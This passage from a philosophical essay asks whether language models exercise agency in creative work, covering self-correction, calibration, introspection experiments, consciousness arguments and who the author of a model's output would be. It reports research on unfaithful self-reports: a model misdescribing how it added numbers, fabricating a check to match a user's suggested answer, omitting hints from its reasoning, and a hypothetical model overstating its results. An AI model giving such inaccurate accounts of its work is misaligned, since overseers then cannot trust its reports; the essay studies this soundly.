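Gladys Tyen and colleagues found in the same year that models were bad at locating a mistake in a chain of reasoning but could often correct it once someone told them where it was. So their weakness was mainly in evaluating the reasoning, not correcting it.

Reinforcement learning has since changed this. In 2024, Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models on their own attempts to correct their answers. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's second attempts at competition mathematics problems were 11.2 percentage points less accurate than its first. After training, they were 4.4 points more accurate, with no outside hint about which answers were wrong.

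DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that its model R1-Zero had learned similar habits without examples of correction. The company trained the model with rewards for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the right format. Its accuracy on a difficult American mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its reasoning grew longer, and it began to stop, reconsider earlier steps and try other methods. Like a GAN, R1-Zero depended on evaluation in training, but it also learned to do some evaluation itself while it worked.

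A model that writes "wait, let me check" isn't necessarily checking anything. Zichen Liu and colleagues found later in 2025 that some base models already produced such phrases before this training, and that answers containing them weren't reliably more accurate. Better evidence is a model finding a particular error and changing its next steps to fix it. Kumar and colleagues provided this kind of evidence by measuring how often the second answer improved on the first.

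### Confidence and knowing when to stop

To decide whether work needs more attention, a producer needs some idea of how likely it is to be wrong. A model is *well calibrated* if its confidence matches its success rate. For example, about 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely to be right should be right. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had language models propose answers and then estimate the probability that each was true. The larger models were fairly well calibrated when the questions were suitably formatted. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was very well calibrated on a set of exam questions after the first phase of training, but much less so after the later phases.

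Reasoning models seem to have more information about their mistakes than they use. In 2025, Anqi Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer it had reached partway through its reasoning was correct. Using the probe to end the reasoning early saved 24% of the tokens without making the final answers worse. Without the probe, the model had kept reasoning after reaching answers that its internal activity indicated were probably right.

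Some models went on for far too long. In 2024, Xingyu Chen and colleagues asked an early reasoning model from Alibaba for the sum of 2 and 3, and it worked through 13 solutions. Models can also stop too soon. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) added the word "Wait" whenever their model was about to finish, to make it continue. Its score on a mathematics exam rose from 50% to 57%. The exam has only 30 questions, so the model gained just two, but in those cases it could find a better answer and would otherwise have stopped without it.

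Models still have difficulty stopping on hard problems. Scientific American describes a system in which ChatGPT, when stuck on a research mathematics problem, could consult a "council" of other models. It solved six or seven problems out of ten, the best result of the systems compared. But the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid said that such combinations of models sometimes ran up almost $1,000 in charges and still reached a wrong answer. People also spend years on failed proofs, so persistence alone isn't a fault. However, a good mathematician will often notice that an approach has stopped producing anything new, and will put it aside or publish only the part that works.

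Most of these experiments use questions with a right answer. A poet has to stop when further changes would make the poem worse, and a model can do this only as well as it can compare two versions of the poem. Given how models judge stories, it probably compares versions less reliably than it checks a sum.

### Image systems that inspect their drafts

An ordinary diffusion model builds an image in repeated steps, which is a little like revising, but none of the steps counts the objects in the image. If the user asked for three clocks and four have begun to take shape, the next steps will usually make all four sharper.

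In 2023, Tsung-Han Wu and colleagues built a system that adds a checking step to image generation. After the system generates a picture, an object detector finds what is in it, and a language model compares the result with the prompt. The language model then lists changes, such as removing one clock or moving another, and the system edits the picture and checks it again. It stops when the picture matches the prompt or after a set number of rounds.

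Revising a picture using feedback can be much more efficient than making many pictures and choosing the best. In Reflect-DiT, published by Shufan Li and colleagues in 2025, a model that processes pictures and text writes comments on each draft, and the image network receives the drafts and comments when it generates the next one. It scored 0.81 on GenEval, the test of object counts and positions, with 20 pictures per prompt. The previous best score was 0.80, from a system with a larger image network that generated 2,048 pictures per prompt and kept the best, without using what was wrong with one picture to make the next.

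Some commercial image generators now do something similar. According to Google's documentation from November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro Image generates up to two interim images to test the composition before the final one.

These systems come much closer to self-monitoring than a GAN does. They mostly check whether the picture matches the request, which may take little judgement. Counting the clocks in a picture is like a bricklayer checking a wall with a spirit level. A painter also considers whether the third clock spoils the picture's balance, and GenEval doesn't measure whether a system can do that.

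### Whether a model knows what it is doing

Someone who monitors her work usually knows what she is doing and can answer Anscombe's "why?" question about it. Lindsey and colleagues, who ran the couplet experiment, also compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 with its internal computation. One set of features estimated the answer at about 92, and another determined the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method, in which you add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

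The explanation describes a correct way to do the sum, but not the way the model did it. The model presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned separately to add by predicting the answers. In Anscombe's terms, the explanation isn't even a good detective's list, since a detective writes down what the shopper actually bought.

People make similar mistakes. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. People also can't report what their neurons do when they add. But someone who rounds 59 up to 60, adds 36 and subtracts 1 can normally describe those steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly described the steps it used, which people usually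 get right.

Writing out each step doesn't reliably avoid this problem, because the steps can misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round the result down, and mentioned that they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives exactly 4. Its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested 4 to find a cosine that would fit. The true value is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3. The model's working looked like a check, but it could not have revealed the error because it started from the suggested answer.

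In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often reasoning models leave out influences on their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to the one in the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Written reasoning can therefore guide a model's work and still omit some of what influenced it.

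In October 2025, Lindsey published experiments on whether models can ever report their internal states accurately. He recorded a model's activity in response to a word such as "bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words. After telling the model that he might plant a thought this way, he added the difference to its activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed one. The model succeeded only if it reported a planted thought, named the right concept, and noticed the thought before writing anything that could give the concept away.

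When Lindsey planted thoughts in Claude Opus 4.1 at the best strength and in the best layer of the network, the model detected and named them about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never reported a thought. Guessing can't explain these results, because a guesser would raise false alarms and would rarely name the right word. The model therefore has some access to its own states, but that access is unreliable even under favorable conditions.

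Another of Lindsey's experiments tests intention more directly. He asked a model about a sentence describing a crooked painting and made its reply begin with "bread", a word it would not have chosen. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually apologised and called the word an accident. Lindsey then repeated the trial but inserted the concept of bread into the model's activity from before the reply. This made the model more likely to accept the word as its own, and it sometimes invented a reason for it.

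When the model judges whether it meant a word, it seems to check what it was representing before the word appeared as well as whether the word fits, much like comparing a basket with a shopping list. But the model accepted a planted representation as its own and made up a reason to go with it. This is very different from the knowledge that Anscombe thought people normally have of their actions.

Lindsey also found that models could strengthen a representation on request. When told to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence, they represented aquariums more strongly than when told not to think about them. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises a similar test by Julius Kamp on Google's Gemma 3 27B, using 50 concepts and 50 neutral sentences. For one measure, GPT-4.1 scored how strongly a description of the model's internal activity featured the concept.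 The average score was 54.4 when the model was told to think about the concept and 1.2 when it was told not to. A simpler measure showed a less clear difference between the two conditions. Overall, the model was much better at strengthening a concept than at suppressing it, though writing can require both, as when a poet writes about her father's coat and has decided not to mention his death.

The final evaluation of a piece of work is often the maker's own account of it. Suppose a model tries to invent a better way to train AI systems, achieves only a small part of the improvement it aimed for, and writes a report that overstates the result.

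The model may have misjudged its results, which would be a failure of self-monitoring. It could also have represented them correctly and written a flattering report anyway, perhaps because people or model judges had rewarded confident reports in training. In that case its self-monitoring would have worked, and the fault would lie in its reporting. A reader can't tell from the report alone which explanation is correct. Researchers could train a probe on experiments whose success they had already measured, then use it to check whether the model's internal activity represented the disappointing result while it was writing the report.

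## Whether agency requires consciousness or responsibility

Gaut's four conditions include neither consciousness nor responsibility. A poet who spends a week on a sonnet normally has both. She is aware of trying to express something about her father, and she will answer for the poem if her family thinks it cruel. Some philosophers hold that a language model could plan its rhymes, prove theorems and correct its own mistakes and still not be an agent, because it experiences nothing or because it can't take responsibility for what it writes.

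### The argument from consciousness

1. An agent acts on intentional states, meaning states that are about something, such as a belief that line nine is too long or a desire to shorten it.
2. A state is intentional only if it could become conscious.
3. Language models are not conscious.
4. So language models have no intentional states and are not agents.

"Intentional" has a broader meaning here than in "intentional action". The belief that it is raining is intentional in this sense, although nobody holds it on purpose.

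The argument has a gap. A woman in dreamless sleep isn't conscious, but she still believes that Paris is in France, and that belief could become conscious when she wakes. The conclusion follows only if nothing in a language model could become conscious, which is much harder to establish than that models aren't conscious now.

### Making things without conscious intentions

Helliwell thinks creativity needs only the kind of agency that goals can explain, which is one reason to resist the argument at the start. Her opponents think it needs conscious intentions. Pearson and colleagues' condition is that one acts on goals one consciously represents and desires, and they read Gaut's example of spilled paint as a case where the person who tripped did not consciously intend a painting. But that person had no intention to paint, conscious or unconscious, so we can't tell from the example whether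 an unconscious intention would have been enough.

Artists often seem to work without conscious intentions. Pearson and colleagues cite Boden and the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan, who point out that many artists have no clear idea of what they are making and can't explain afterwards how they made it. The philosopher Tom McClelland gave the interview site Thought Economics the example of Paul McCartney, who says he woke one morning with the whole of "Yesterday" in his mind. Tectonic plates make something new when they push up a mountain, but they aren't creative. McClelland thinks creativity requires something like agency, such as having a project or looking for new ways to do something, but he doesn't think consciousness makes the difference.

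The example is weaker evidence against the consciousness condition than it seems. An essential step happened while McCartney slept, but he was conscious before and after it. He was awake when he decided the tune was worth keeping, spent weeks asking people whether they had heard it before, and replaced his first lyrics. A defender of the condition can say that the tune is McCartney's work partly because he took it up when he woke. A language model that is never conscious could not take up its output in this way.

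In *Does artificial creativity require artificial consciousness?* (2026), which Pearson and colleagues quote, McClelland says that it "costs the advocate of artificial creativity nothing" to deny that agency requires consciousness. Opponents can just as easily insist that it does, and he calls the result a "dialectical stalemate". Pearson and colleagues avoid the stalemate by arguing that creativity doesn't need intentional agency. That is reasonable in a theory of creativity, but it doesn't help determine whether the producer was an agent.

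The stalemate will last as long as both sides consult only their intuitions about the word "agency". To break it, someone would have to identify something agents do when they make things and show that it requires experience. Searle tried to show that thinking about anything at all requires experience.

### Searle's connection principle

Searle's *connection principle* is the claim that every unconscious intentional state must be accessible in principle to consciousness. He starts from the fact that we always think of things under some aspects and not others, which he calls aspectual shape. A thirsty man who has never heard of chemistry wants water but doesn't want H₂O under that description, although any glass that satisfies one desire would satisfy the other. Searle argues that the man's behaviour and neurons can't by themselves settle which desire he has, since he would reach for the same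 glass either way. When the man thinks consciously about what he wants, he is aware of wanting it as water.

While the man sleeps, his brain contains only neurons in various states, none of them conscious. Searle concludes that one of those states is a desire for water only because it could cause a conscious thought of water. Other brain processes could never cause a conscious thought. For example, when you turn your head, a reflex moves your eyes the other way to keep your view steady. The eyes move as if they were following a rule, but Searle holds that no mental state is involved. By the same reasoning, the "rabbit" features that shaped Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplet would be about rabbits only if they could cause a conscious thought of a rabbit.

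Those features seem to have something like an aspect anyway. The model needed a rhyme for "grab it", and "rabbit" rhymes with it but "bunny" doesn't. A representation that didn't distinguish the two words couldn't have set up the rhyme, so the model represented the animal under one description and not the other, and this affected its output. Searle would reply that we are the ones who interpret the features as being about an animal. He may be right about what the features mean, but the example still weakens his claim that only consciousness can make one aspect differ from another.

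The principle also has trouble with ordinary unconscious beliefs. Schröder (2010), in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, objects that a mental state that is only potentially conscious doesn't keep its aspectual shape, as an actually conscious one does. A block of ice could melt, but this doesn't make it liquid now. Similarly, if aspects exist only in conscious thought, the woman's belief has none while she sleeps, and it is hard to see how it is a belief about Paris. If it does have an aspect then, something other than consciousness supplies it, and a machine might have that too. *Consciousness and the first person* traces the problem to Searle's assumption that having a subjective point of view implies being conscious, and rejects the assumption.

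In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore argue against Searle's principle. When a word is on the tip of your tongue, you can often guess its first letter and number of syllables, so some unconscious state of yours is already about that word. Fodor and Lepore argue that this state may behave so differently from consciously remembering the word that the two can't be the same state. If so, the unconscious state could never have been conscious, even though it was about the word. They admit that this objection is technical. Their more basic complaint is that Searle never explains why being about something should depend on possible consciousness rather than on some other property.

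The tip-of-the-tongue example gives little support to the view that language models have beliefs, because it comes from a creature that is conscious most of the day. Fodor and Lepore find it plausible that there can't be an "intentional zombie", a creature that has intentional states but could never have conscious ones. Psychologists don't need such creatures to exist, since they study people, but a language model with beliefs and no possible experience would be one. Anyone who claims that such a model has beliefs has to rely on the complaint that nobody has explained the connection between intentional states and consciousness. That is a good reason not to accept the principle, but it doesn't show that the principle is false.

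### Whether models are conscious

In *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, McClelland (2024) uses "conscious" to mean that there is something it is like to be the system, as there presumably is to be a cat. Biological theories hold that consciousness depends on living tissue, so no program on a silicon chip will have it. Functional theories hold that it depends on how a system processes information, so a suitable program could have it. McClelland argues that both camps overestimate what the evidence shows, and that agnosticism is the only justifiable position. The University of Cambridge reported in December 2025 that he expects no valid test for consciousness in the foreseeable future.

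Asking a model whether it is conscious doesn't settle the matter. McClelland would believe a person or an alien who described their inner life fluently, but language models learned to talk from people who were describing theirs. He borrows the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's comparison of a language model to an actor playing roles. One of those roles is a conscious being talking about its consciousness. By contrast, Hammond (2026) argues in *Time to take AI consciousness seriously* that Claude and ChatGPT have experiences.

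If McClelland is right, the argument from consciousness can't establish that models are not agents. Someone who accepts its other premises should conclude only that nobody knows whether models are agents, or even whether they have beliefs.

Some of this uncertainty would disappear if "conscious" had a weaker meaning. Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* (2025) reports on a white paper that separates *functional* consciousness, roughly what a system can do with its information, from *phenomenal* consciousness, which is experience itself. Researchers can test for the functional kind. Lindsey's experiments with planted concepts suggest that a model can occasionally report some of its own states. If the connection principle required only functional consciousness, some of a model's states could count as intentional. But Searle means experience, so no test of functional consciousness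 could show that a model meets his requirement.

### Commitment and ownership

A different argument does without consciousness, at least on the surface. It applies Paul and Stokes's point about praise and responsibility to language models:

1. A producer that exercises agency in making something can earn praise for it.
2. To earn praise for a work, a producer must own it, in the sense of standing behind it and being answerable for it.
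3. Language models own nothing they produce.
4. So they do not exercise agency in production.

The engineer Joseph Keshet defends the claim about ownership in the most detail. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), he argues that moral responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency". Someone who deliberately deceives a friend has committed himself to a course of action, and the friend can demand that he justify it, whereas someone who hurts a friend during an epileptic seizure has made no such commitment. Keshet thinks an agent can make commitments only if it has states that mean something to it and can take its actions as its own. He also thinks these abilities are all the free will that responsibility requires.

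Keshet compares a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard with a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C. The person is mistaken, but the thermometer is only malfunctioning, because the number means nothing to it. He argues that language models are like the thermometer, because they learn which words tend to follow which and have no perspective from which to endorse or disown what they generate.

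Part of Keshet's evidence is out of date. He writes that models are always given the correct earlier words during training, and that sampling plays no part in it. This is true of the first phase of training but not of reinforcement learning, which scores answers the model sampled itself. Still, a system can learn from the score of an answer without regarding the answer as its own, so the correction doesn't refute his conclusion.

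Keshet extends this argument to reasoning models. Some methods have a model generate several answers and pick the most frequent one, which, as he says, isn't the same as weighing reasons and accepting one of the answers. That description fits less well when a model finds a wrong step and changes course because of it, since a vote among finished answers takes no account of why any of them is wrong.

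### Temperature zero and neural noise

The title of Keshet's paper refers to the random draw that picks each token. He argues that this randomness makes a model's answers unpredictable but does not make the model their author, so their variety is not a sign of choice. *Consciousness and Creativity* similarly compares even a modest kind of computational creativity to a throw of dice, because the program has no aims or intent of its own.

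Developers can turn the randomness off. In the earlier example, "bright" had a 50% chance of following "The moon is". At a temperature of 0.1, its chance rises to about 99.4%, and at temperature zero the program always takes the most likely token. Apart from small rounding differences, the same prompt then produces the same poem. If the random draw were what stopped models from being authors, a model at temperature zero would have a better claim to its poems than the same model at temperature 1. That seems absurd, and Keshet doesn't believe it. He counts always taking the most likely token as another sampling method, and he says that free will doesn't depend on unpredictability. So his case depends almost entirely on the claim that a model's states mean nothing to it, and his point about sampling only rebuts one bad argument for the other side.

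Chance doesn't destroy authorship either. When a signal reaches a junction between human neurons, whether the junction releases its chemical messenger is partly a matter of chance. Suppose a poet has equally good reasons for choosing "weeping" and "sobbing", and one such chance event tips her towards "sobbing". She is still the author of the word, because her sense of the poem had reduced thousands of possible words to those two, and she would have defended either.

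Where the randomness occurs matters less than who decides to use it. The noise is inside the poet's brain, while a program draws the random number after the network has finished its calculation. But the composer John Cage tossed coins to settle notes and durations in *Music of Changes* (1951), and he is still its composer even though the coins were outside his head. Cage decided to use the coins, whereas a developer or user sets a model's temperature. A model can respond to a draw once it has happened, but it doesn't decide whether to leave the matter to chance.

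Researchers could separate the model's contribution from that of the random draw by running the same prompt for a birthday sonnet 100 times with different random numbers. If 95 of the sonnets ended on "years" while the rest of the wording varied, the ending would be a stable product of the model and the prompt rather than an accident of the draw. It still wouldn't be a commitment, and that is the part of Keshet's argument his critics have to answer.

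### Functionalists and compatibilists

Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects. On their view, a belief that line nine is too long is whatever state arises from counting eleven syllables and leads the poet to cut one. Keshet answers that having the same inputs and outputs as a person doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. This answers behaviourists, who consider only inputs and outputs, better than it answers functionalists, who also consider how internal states affect one another. Keshet also allows that meaning of the right kind may have a purely physical basis. If it does, he needs to explain which physical processes provide it and why those in a computer can't. He relies on Searle and on Harnad, who argued that symbols must be connected to the world to mean anything to a system, but their arguments leave that question open.

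Compatibilists hold that an action can be free even if earlier events determined it, as long as it comes from a process that responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this, but says that models follow statistical correlations and don't recognise reasons as reasons. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza test for responsiveness to reasons by asking whether the same process would have led to a different action if there had been a good reason for one. GPT-4 stopped hinting at bananas once the user had said "banana", so it passed in that narrow case. Keshet can say that it responded to the word without grasping it as a reason, but that objection again depends entirely on the claim about meaning.

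Fischer and Ravizza also require agents to have taken responsibility for the way they act, which includes seeing themselves as the source of what they do and as fair targets for praise and blame. Models do much worse on this condition. When Lindsey made a model write "bread", it usually disowned the word, which is some evidence against Keshet's claim that nothing in a model tracks ownership. But planting the concept beforehand could lead the model to accept the word as its own. We would doubt a poet's claim to a line if a hypnotist could so easily make her accept it as hers.

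Keshet's example of missing commitment is a model that writes that people ought to keep their promises and, in another conversation, justifies breaking one. People do this too, and the two statements may not conflict, since a medical emergency can justify breaking a promise to meet for lunch. Keshet adds that the model cannot reconcile the statements. Anyone can test this claim by showing the model both texts and asking it to reconcile them.

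How a model responds to criticism would be a more informative test. A poet who is committed to a line will keep it when an objection is silly and change it when the objection is good. Suppose a model changed its line after 80% of good objections and 75% of silly ones. It would be responding mainly to being criticized, and it would be hard to call the line its own. If it changed the line after 80% of good objections and only 10% of silly ones, it would at least be behaving as a committed poet does.

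### Praise without moral responsibility

Keshet concludes that models are not morally responsible. Even if he is right, that doesn't settle whether they exercise agency in what they produce. The child who paints a pink cat is too young to bear full moral responsibility for much, but she painted it on purpose, and her father can sincerely praise the ears. The philosopher Gary Watson separates whether an action expresses what someone cares about from whether others may hold them to account for it. Agency in making a picture seems to require at most that the picture express something of its maker's aims and standards.

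Praise is also a poor test of whether a producer was an agent. To decide whether the child deserves praise for the ears, her father has to know whether she meant to paint them and whether she could tell good ears from bad. Likewise, we would have to settle what a model aimed at, understood and checked before we could say what it deserved for its sonnet, so we can't use the claim that it deserves nothing as evidence about its agency.

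Pearson and colleagues suggest that when people call an AI system creative, they express approval without implying that it deserves anything, much as a cook may approve of a sharp knife. This explains how someone can sincerely call a system creative without regarding it as responsible. It also means that such approval is not evidence that an agent produced the work.

### If consciousness were required

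If consciousness were a fifth condition, separate from Gaut's four, the verdicts on those four would not change. Claude 3.5 Haiku would still have written a line to end in "rabbit", and reasoning models would still correct some of their mistakes. But meeting the four conditions would no longer be enough for agency in production. A model would also have to be conscious, and McClelland thinks nobody can tell whether any model is.

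If consciousness were instead part of the conditions themselves, so that a purpose had to be conscious and understanding had to be a conscious grasp of meaning, the favourable verdicts would become uncertain. A model's representation of a rhyme could guide the line it writes without being a purpose in this sense. The proof about invariant subspaces would still be evidence of ability, but no longer of understanding, and finding and fixing an error would not be enough to show that a model monitors itself.

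Consciousness wouldn't change the unfavourable verdicts. A GAN's generator doesn't evaluate the picture it is making, whether or not it is conscious. A model that gives every AI-written story the same score isn't distinguishing better stories from worse ones, and conscious experience wouldn't change the scores. The verdict on judgement would therefore change least, because the evidence for judgement was already the weakest.

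A requirement this strict would also exclude some human work. If every step had to be conscious, the tune of "Yesterday" would not qualify, because it came to McCartney in his sleep. A milder rule could require only that the producer be conscious at some point while making the thing. McCartney would meet that rule, and whether a model did would again depend on whether it ever has any experience.

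## Which thing would be the agent

When a chatbot generates the birthday sonnet, at least five things could count as its producer: the model's trained parameters, or *weights*; the one conversation in which the poem appears; the character the model plays there; the larger system, including its tools and stored notes; and the people who built the model or asked for the poem. Evidence about one may not apply to another. If the weights account for the understanding but only the conversation has a purpose, we still don't know whether any single thing has both.

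### The trained weights

The weights have the best claim to understanding. The Othello model can track the board because of its weights, which are the same in every game. They also preserve this ability when nobody is running the model, much as a poet still knows how to write sonnets while asleep.

A file of parameters on a disk does nothing until a computer runs it, just as a poet writes nothing while asleep. The file has no aim for line nine of a sonnet, doesn't choose between "weeping" and "sobbing", and can't check a draft. The weights by themselves therefore don't meet the criteria of purpose, judgement and self-monitoring.

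In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) asks which of these things users are talking to. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) list his reasons for ruling out the model: it is an abstract mathematical function, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behavior varies wildly between conversations. The last reason also counts against treating all the running copies of a model as one producer. At any moment they may be generating a birthday sonnet, a cruel parody and a tax letter. Even if they share the aim of helping users, that aim is too general to explain why one sonnet ends on "years".

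The hardware is no better a candidate. One chip can process many conversations at once, and a provider may run successive turns of one conversation in New York, Texas and California. A chip might therefore contribute to fifty poems without producing a complete one.

### One running conversation

Chalmers concludes that users talk to a virtual thing tied to a conversation, which he calls a *thread*. A thread is a series of computing steps, and each step receives the conversation so far from the one before. The steps may run on different machines. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart. Computers around the world may store and update the cart, but the customer has one real cart and can rely on what is in it.

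Chalmers describes these conversation partners as quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Something has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as though it had the belief, whether or not it really does. In a passage quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), Chalmers admits that such states are easy to have, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them too. His account therefore identifies what the agent would be without showing that it is an agent in the philosophical sense.

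For a short poem, a conversation could meet all four conditions. The "rabbit" features guided a line within a single conversation, where a reasoning model can also reread and change its draft. The weights supply whatever understanding and taste the model has.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything in a conversation lasts long enough to be the agent. Beckmann and Butlin explain that the network makes a separate pass for each token. Birch thinks successive passes share only the transcript and the weights, a connection he considers too weak to make a lasting individual. He calls the apparent conversation partner an illusion.

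Beckmann and Butlin reply that each pass also uses results that the network computed and stored at earlier tokens. Meta's Llama 3 70B stores 8 sets of results in each of its 80 layers for every token. The 101st token can therefore draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 sets, each carrying a signal of 128 numbers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's plan to end the line with "rabbit" affected the line's later words through stored results like these.

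The planned rhyme is better evidence of a connection that matters for writing than the number of links is, because a weather simulation also passes huge amounts of data from one step to the next. Birch could reply that the stored results contain no information beyond the transcript and the weights, because the same model can rebuild them from the text. Providers routinely rebuild them when a conversation moves to another server.

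But a different model would rebuild the plan differently. If the provider switches models after the words "His hunger", the new model receives those words but not the old model's plan, so it may end the line on "habit" instead of "rabbit". Chalmers would count both models as parts of one thread, whereas Beckmann and Butlin think that one mind has replaced another. Their view fits authorship better. If one poet begins a line intending to end it on "rabbit" and another ends it on "habit", the line has two authors, even if it reads as though it had one.

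Congdon suggests that threads, if they exist at all, exist only at the level of single tokens. Congdon expects that two models taking turns supplying tokens would still produce coherent text. Perhaps they would, but this would show only that coherent text is poor evidence of a single author. Two poets could also write a coherent line by alternating words, and that possibility doesn't make a poet working alone a new author at every word.

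### The character the model plays

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes that we think of a chatbot as playing a character. It draws on *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by a writer known as Janus. A hidden prompt describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as such an assistant would. The paper compares this to improvised theatre, because the model doesn't start with one fully specified character.

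Their example is the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, then asks yes-or-no questions about it. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits. So it had not chosen an object at the start, although it answered as if it had. Similarly, a model might say that its sonnet is about a particular afternoon by the sea, even though no particular afternoon had been chosen before the user asked.

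Shanahan and colleagues point out that a model could avoid the problem by recording the object in a hidden monologue, which reasoning models can now do. A model can also have a plan without writing it down. When Claude 3.5 Haiku began the second line of its couplet, "rabbit" and "habit" were both active, so it had narrowed the choice but could still end the line on either word.

Shanahan and colleagues call the model, together with the procedure that draws its tokens, a *simulator*. They say it has no agency of its own, "not even in a degraded sense". They attribute beliefs and aims only to the characters it simulates, as one might attribute them to Hamlet. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, cite a GPT model that wrote that public speaking made its heart race and its palms sweat. The description fits a character but not the model, which has no heart or palms.

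This leaves the sonnet without an obvious author. In most of the Sherlock Holmes stories, Dr Watson writes up the cases, but Arthur Conan Doyle wrote the stories. According to *Fictionalism about Personas*, the characters that models play are fictional too. If so, the assistant can't write a real sonnet, just as Watson can't write a real book. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the simulator could be the sonnet's real author, as Doyle is the real author of the Holmes stories. On their view, the sonnet has only a fictional author, unless some person counts as its real one.

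*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends the opposite view, that the character has a real mind and the model only runs it. It argues that we can't predict the conversation efficiently and accurately without attributing mental states to the character. This argument is close to Dennett's intentional stance and has the same weakness, since a description can be useful without identifying what produced the behaviour.

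Some experiments find a basis for characters inside the network. Beckmann and Butlin used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B, an Alibaba model, had drifted from its usual assistant role into that of a conscious being. When they asked who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times. They then shifted the stored results for its own earlier turns about 15% towards the assistant, without changing the text, and it called itself a "language model" all ten times. This was a small test on one model, but it suggests that a character is more than an impression the reader gets from the text.

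A model's preferences can also depend on the character it plays. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Oscar Gilg and colleagues, who found a pattern of activity in a model that tracked how much it favoured a task. The pattern was strong for creative writing and weak for phishing emails when the model played the assistant, but it became strong for phishing when the model played an evil character. So the character may be the right place to look for purpose and judgement.

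Understanding seems to belong more to the underlying model than to the character it plays. In a study by Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues, models that convincingly played historical figures largely kept the same internal representations of what was true. Training that made a model broadly malicious changed those representations more, so understanding isn't completely separate from character. Still, an assistant that writes a sonnet probably relies on the same knowledge of metre as a villain played by the same model.

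An improvising actor also lends her knowledge to her characters, but if she makes up a verse, we credit the actor. She has aims of her own, such as making the audience laugh. A newer version of the role-play view, by Samuel Marks and colleagues and discussed by Berger and Dung, leaves open whether a model resembles such an actor or has no goals apart from those of its characters. If it has no goals of its own, the character is a better candidate for the agent than the model that plays it.

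### The system with tools and memory

An LLM agent's harness can supply things that a single conversation lacks, such as a stored goal, a syllable counter, and notes on failed drafts that carry over from one week to the next. The case for a lasting purpose and self-monitoring is therefore stronger for the whole system than for the model alone. The harness doesn't add much judgement, because the system can judge a metaphor only as well as the model can.

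It is also harder to say where this producer begins and ends. Perrier and Bennett set four conditions for identifying an agent. We must be able to tell it apart from its surroundings, follow it through a single run, recognise it in another run, and describe it without contradiction. They argue that memory and tools don't guarantee that any of these conditions is met. If a poetry system consults an online dictionary, keeps its notes in a file that users can edit, and switches to a cheaper model on Mondays, it isn't obvious whether the dictionary is part of the producer, or whether Monday's system is the same producer as Sunday's.

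Philosophers have asked a similar question about people. In 1998, Chalmers and Andy Clark imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps useful information in a notebook. They argued that the notebook was part of his memory because he always had it with him and automatically trusted it. By that standard, notes the harness adds to every prompt could be part of the system, but a dictionary it uses once would not be.

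Perrier and Bennett observe that companies don't have bodies either, but get an identity from stable institutions such as the law. A poetry system with a fixed goal and protected notes might have enough unity to count as one producer. That depends on its design, so there is no single answer for all LLM agents.

### The people who build and prompt

Some philosophers think the real agency is human. In *Creating Art with AI*, Anscomb considers AICAN, an image generator related to the GAN. Its developers trained it on 80,000 images from five centuries of Western art. They rewarded its generator for pictures that its discriminator classified as art but couldn't assign to an established style. In one test, people thought AICAN's pictures were by human artists 75% of the time, compared with 85% for a set of abstract expressionist works. Ahmed Elgammal, who led the project, gives AICAN sole credit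 when he exhibits the pictures.

Anscomb thinks this is a mistake. AICAN has no beliefs or intentions, so it has no reasons of its own and only follows those of its developers. She accepts that it determines many of the exact shapes and colours and may deserve some credit for production, but she thinks people supply the meaning. For example, in 2018 Elgammal's team exhibited a series of AICAN's distorted portraits under the title *Alternative Facts: The Multi Faces of Untruth*. The title linked the pictures to politics, which AICAN had no way to do.

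Her division of labour works less well for poems, because choosing the words also determines the meaning. Suppose the woman asks for a birthday sonnet and the model compares her mother to a lighthouse. The poem's purpose may come from the woman's request, but she didn't think of the lighthouse. She can adopt the comparison by copying it into a card, just as she could adopt a line someone else wrote for a printed card.

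If the agency is human, it may also be divided among several people. In 2018, Christie's sold *Portrait of Edmond Belamy* for $432,000. The art collective Obvious had made it with a GAN trained on 15,000 portraits. Robbie Barrat, who developed the GAN, received no credit or payment, and Obvious "signed" the picture with part of the algorithm.

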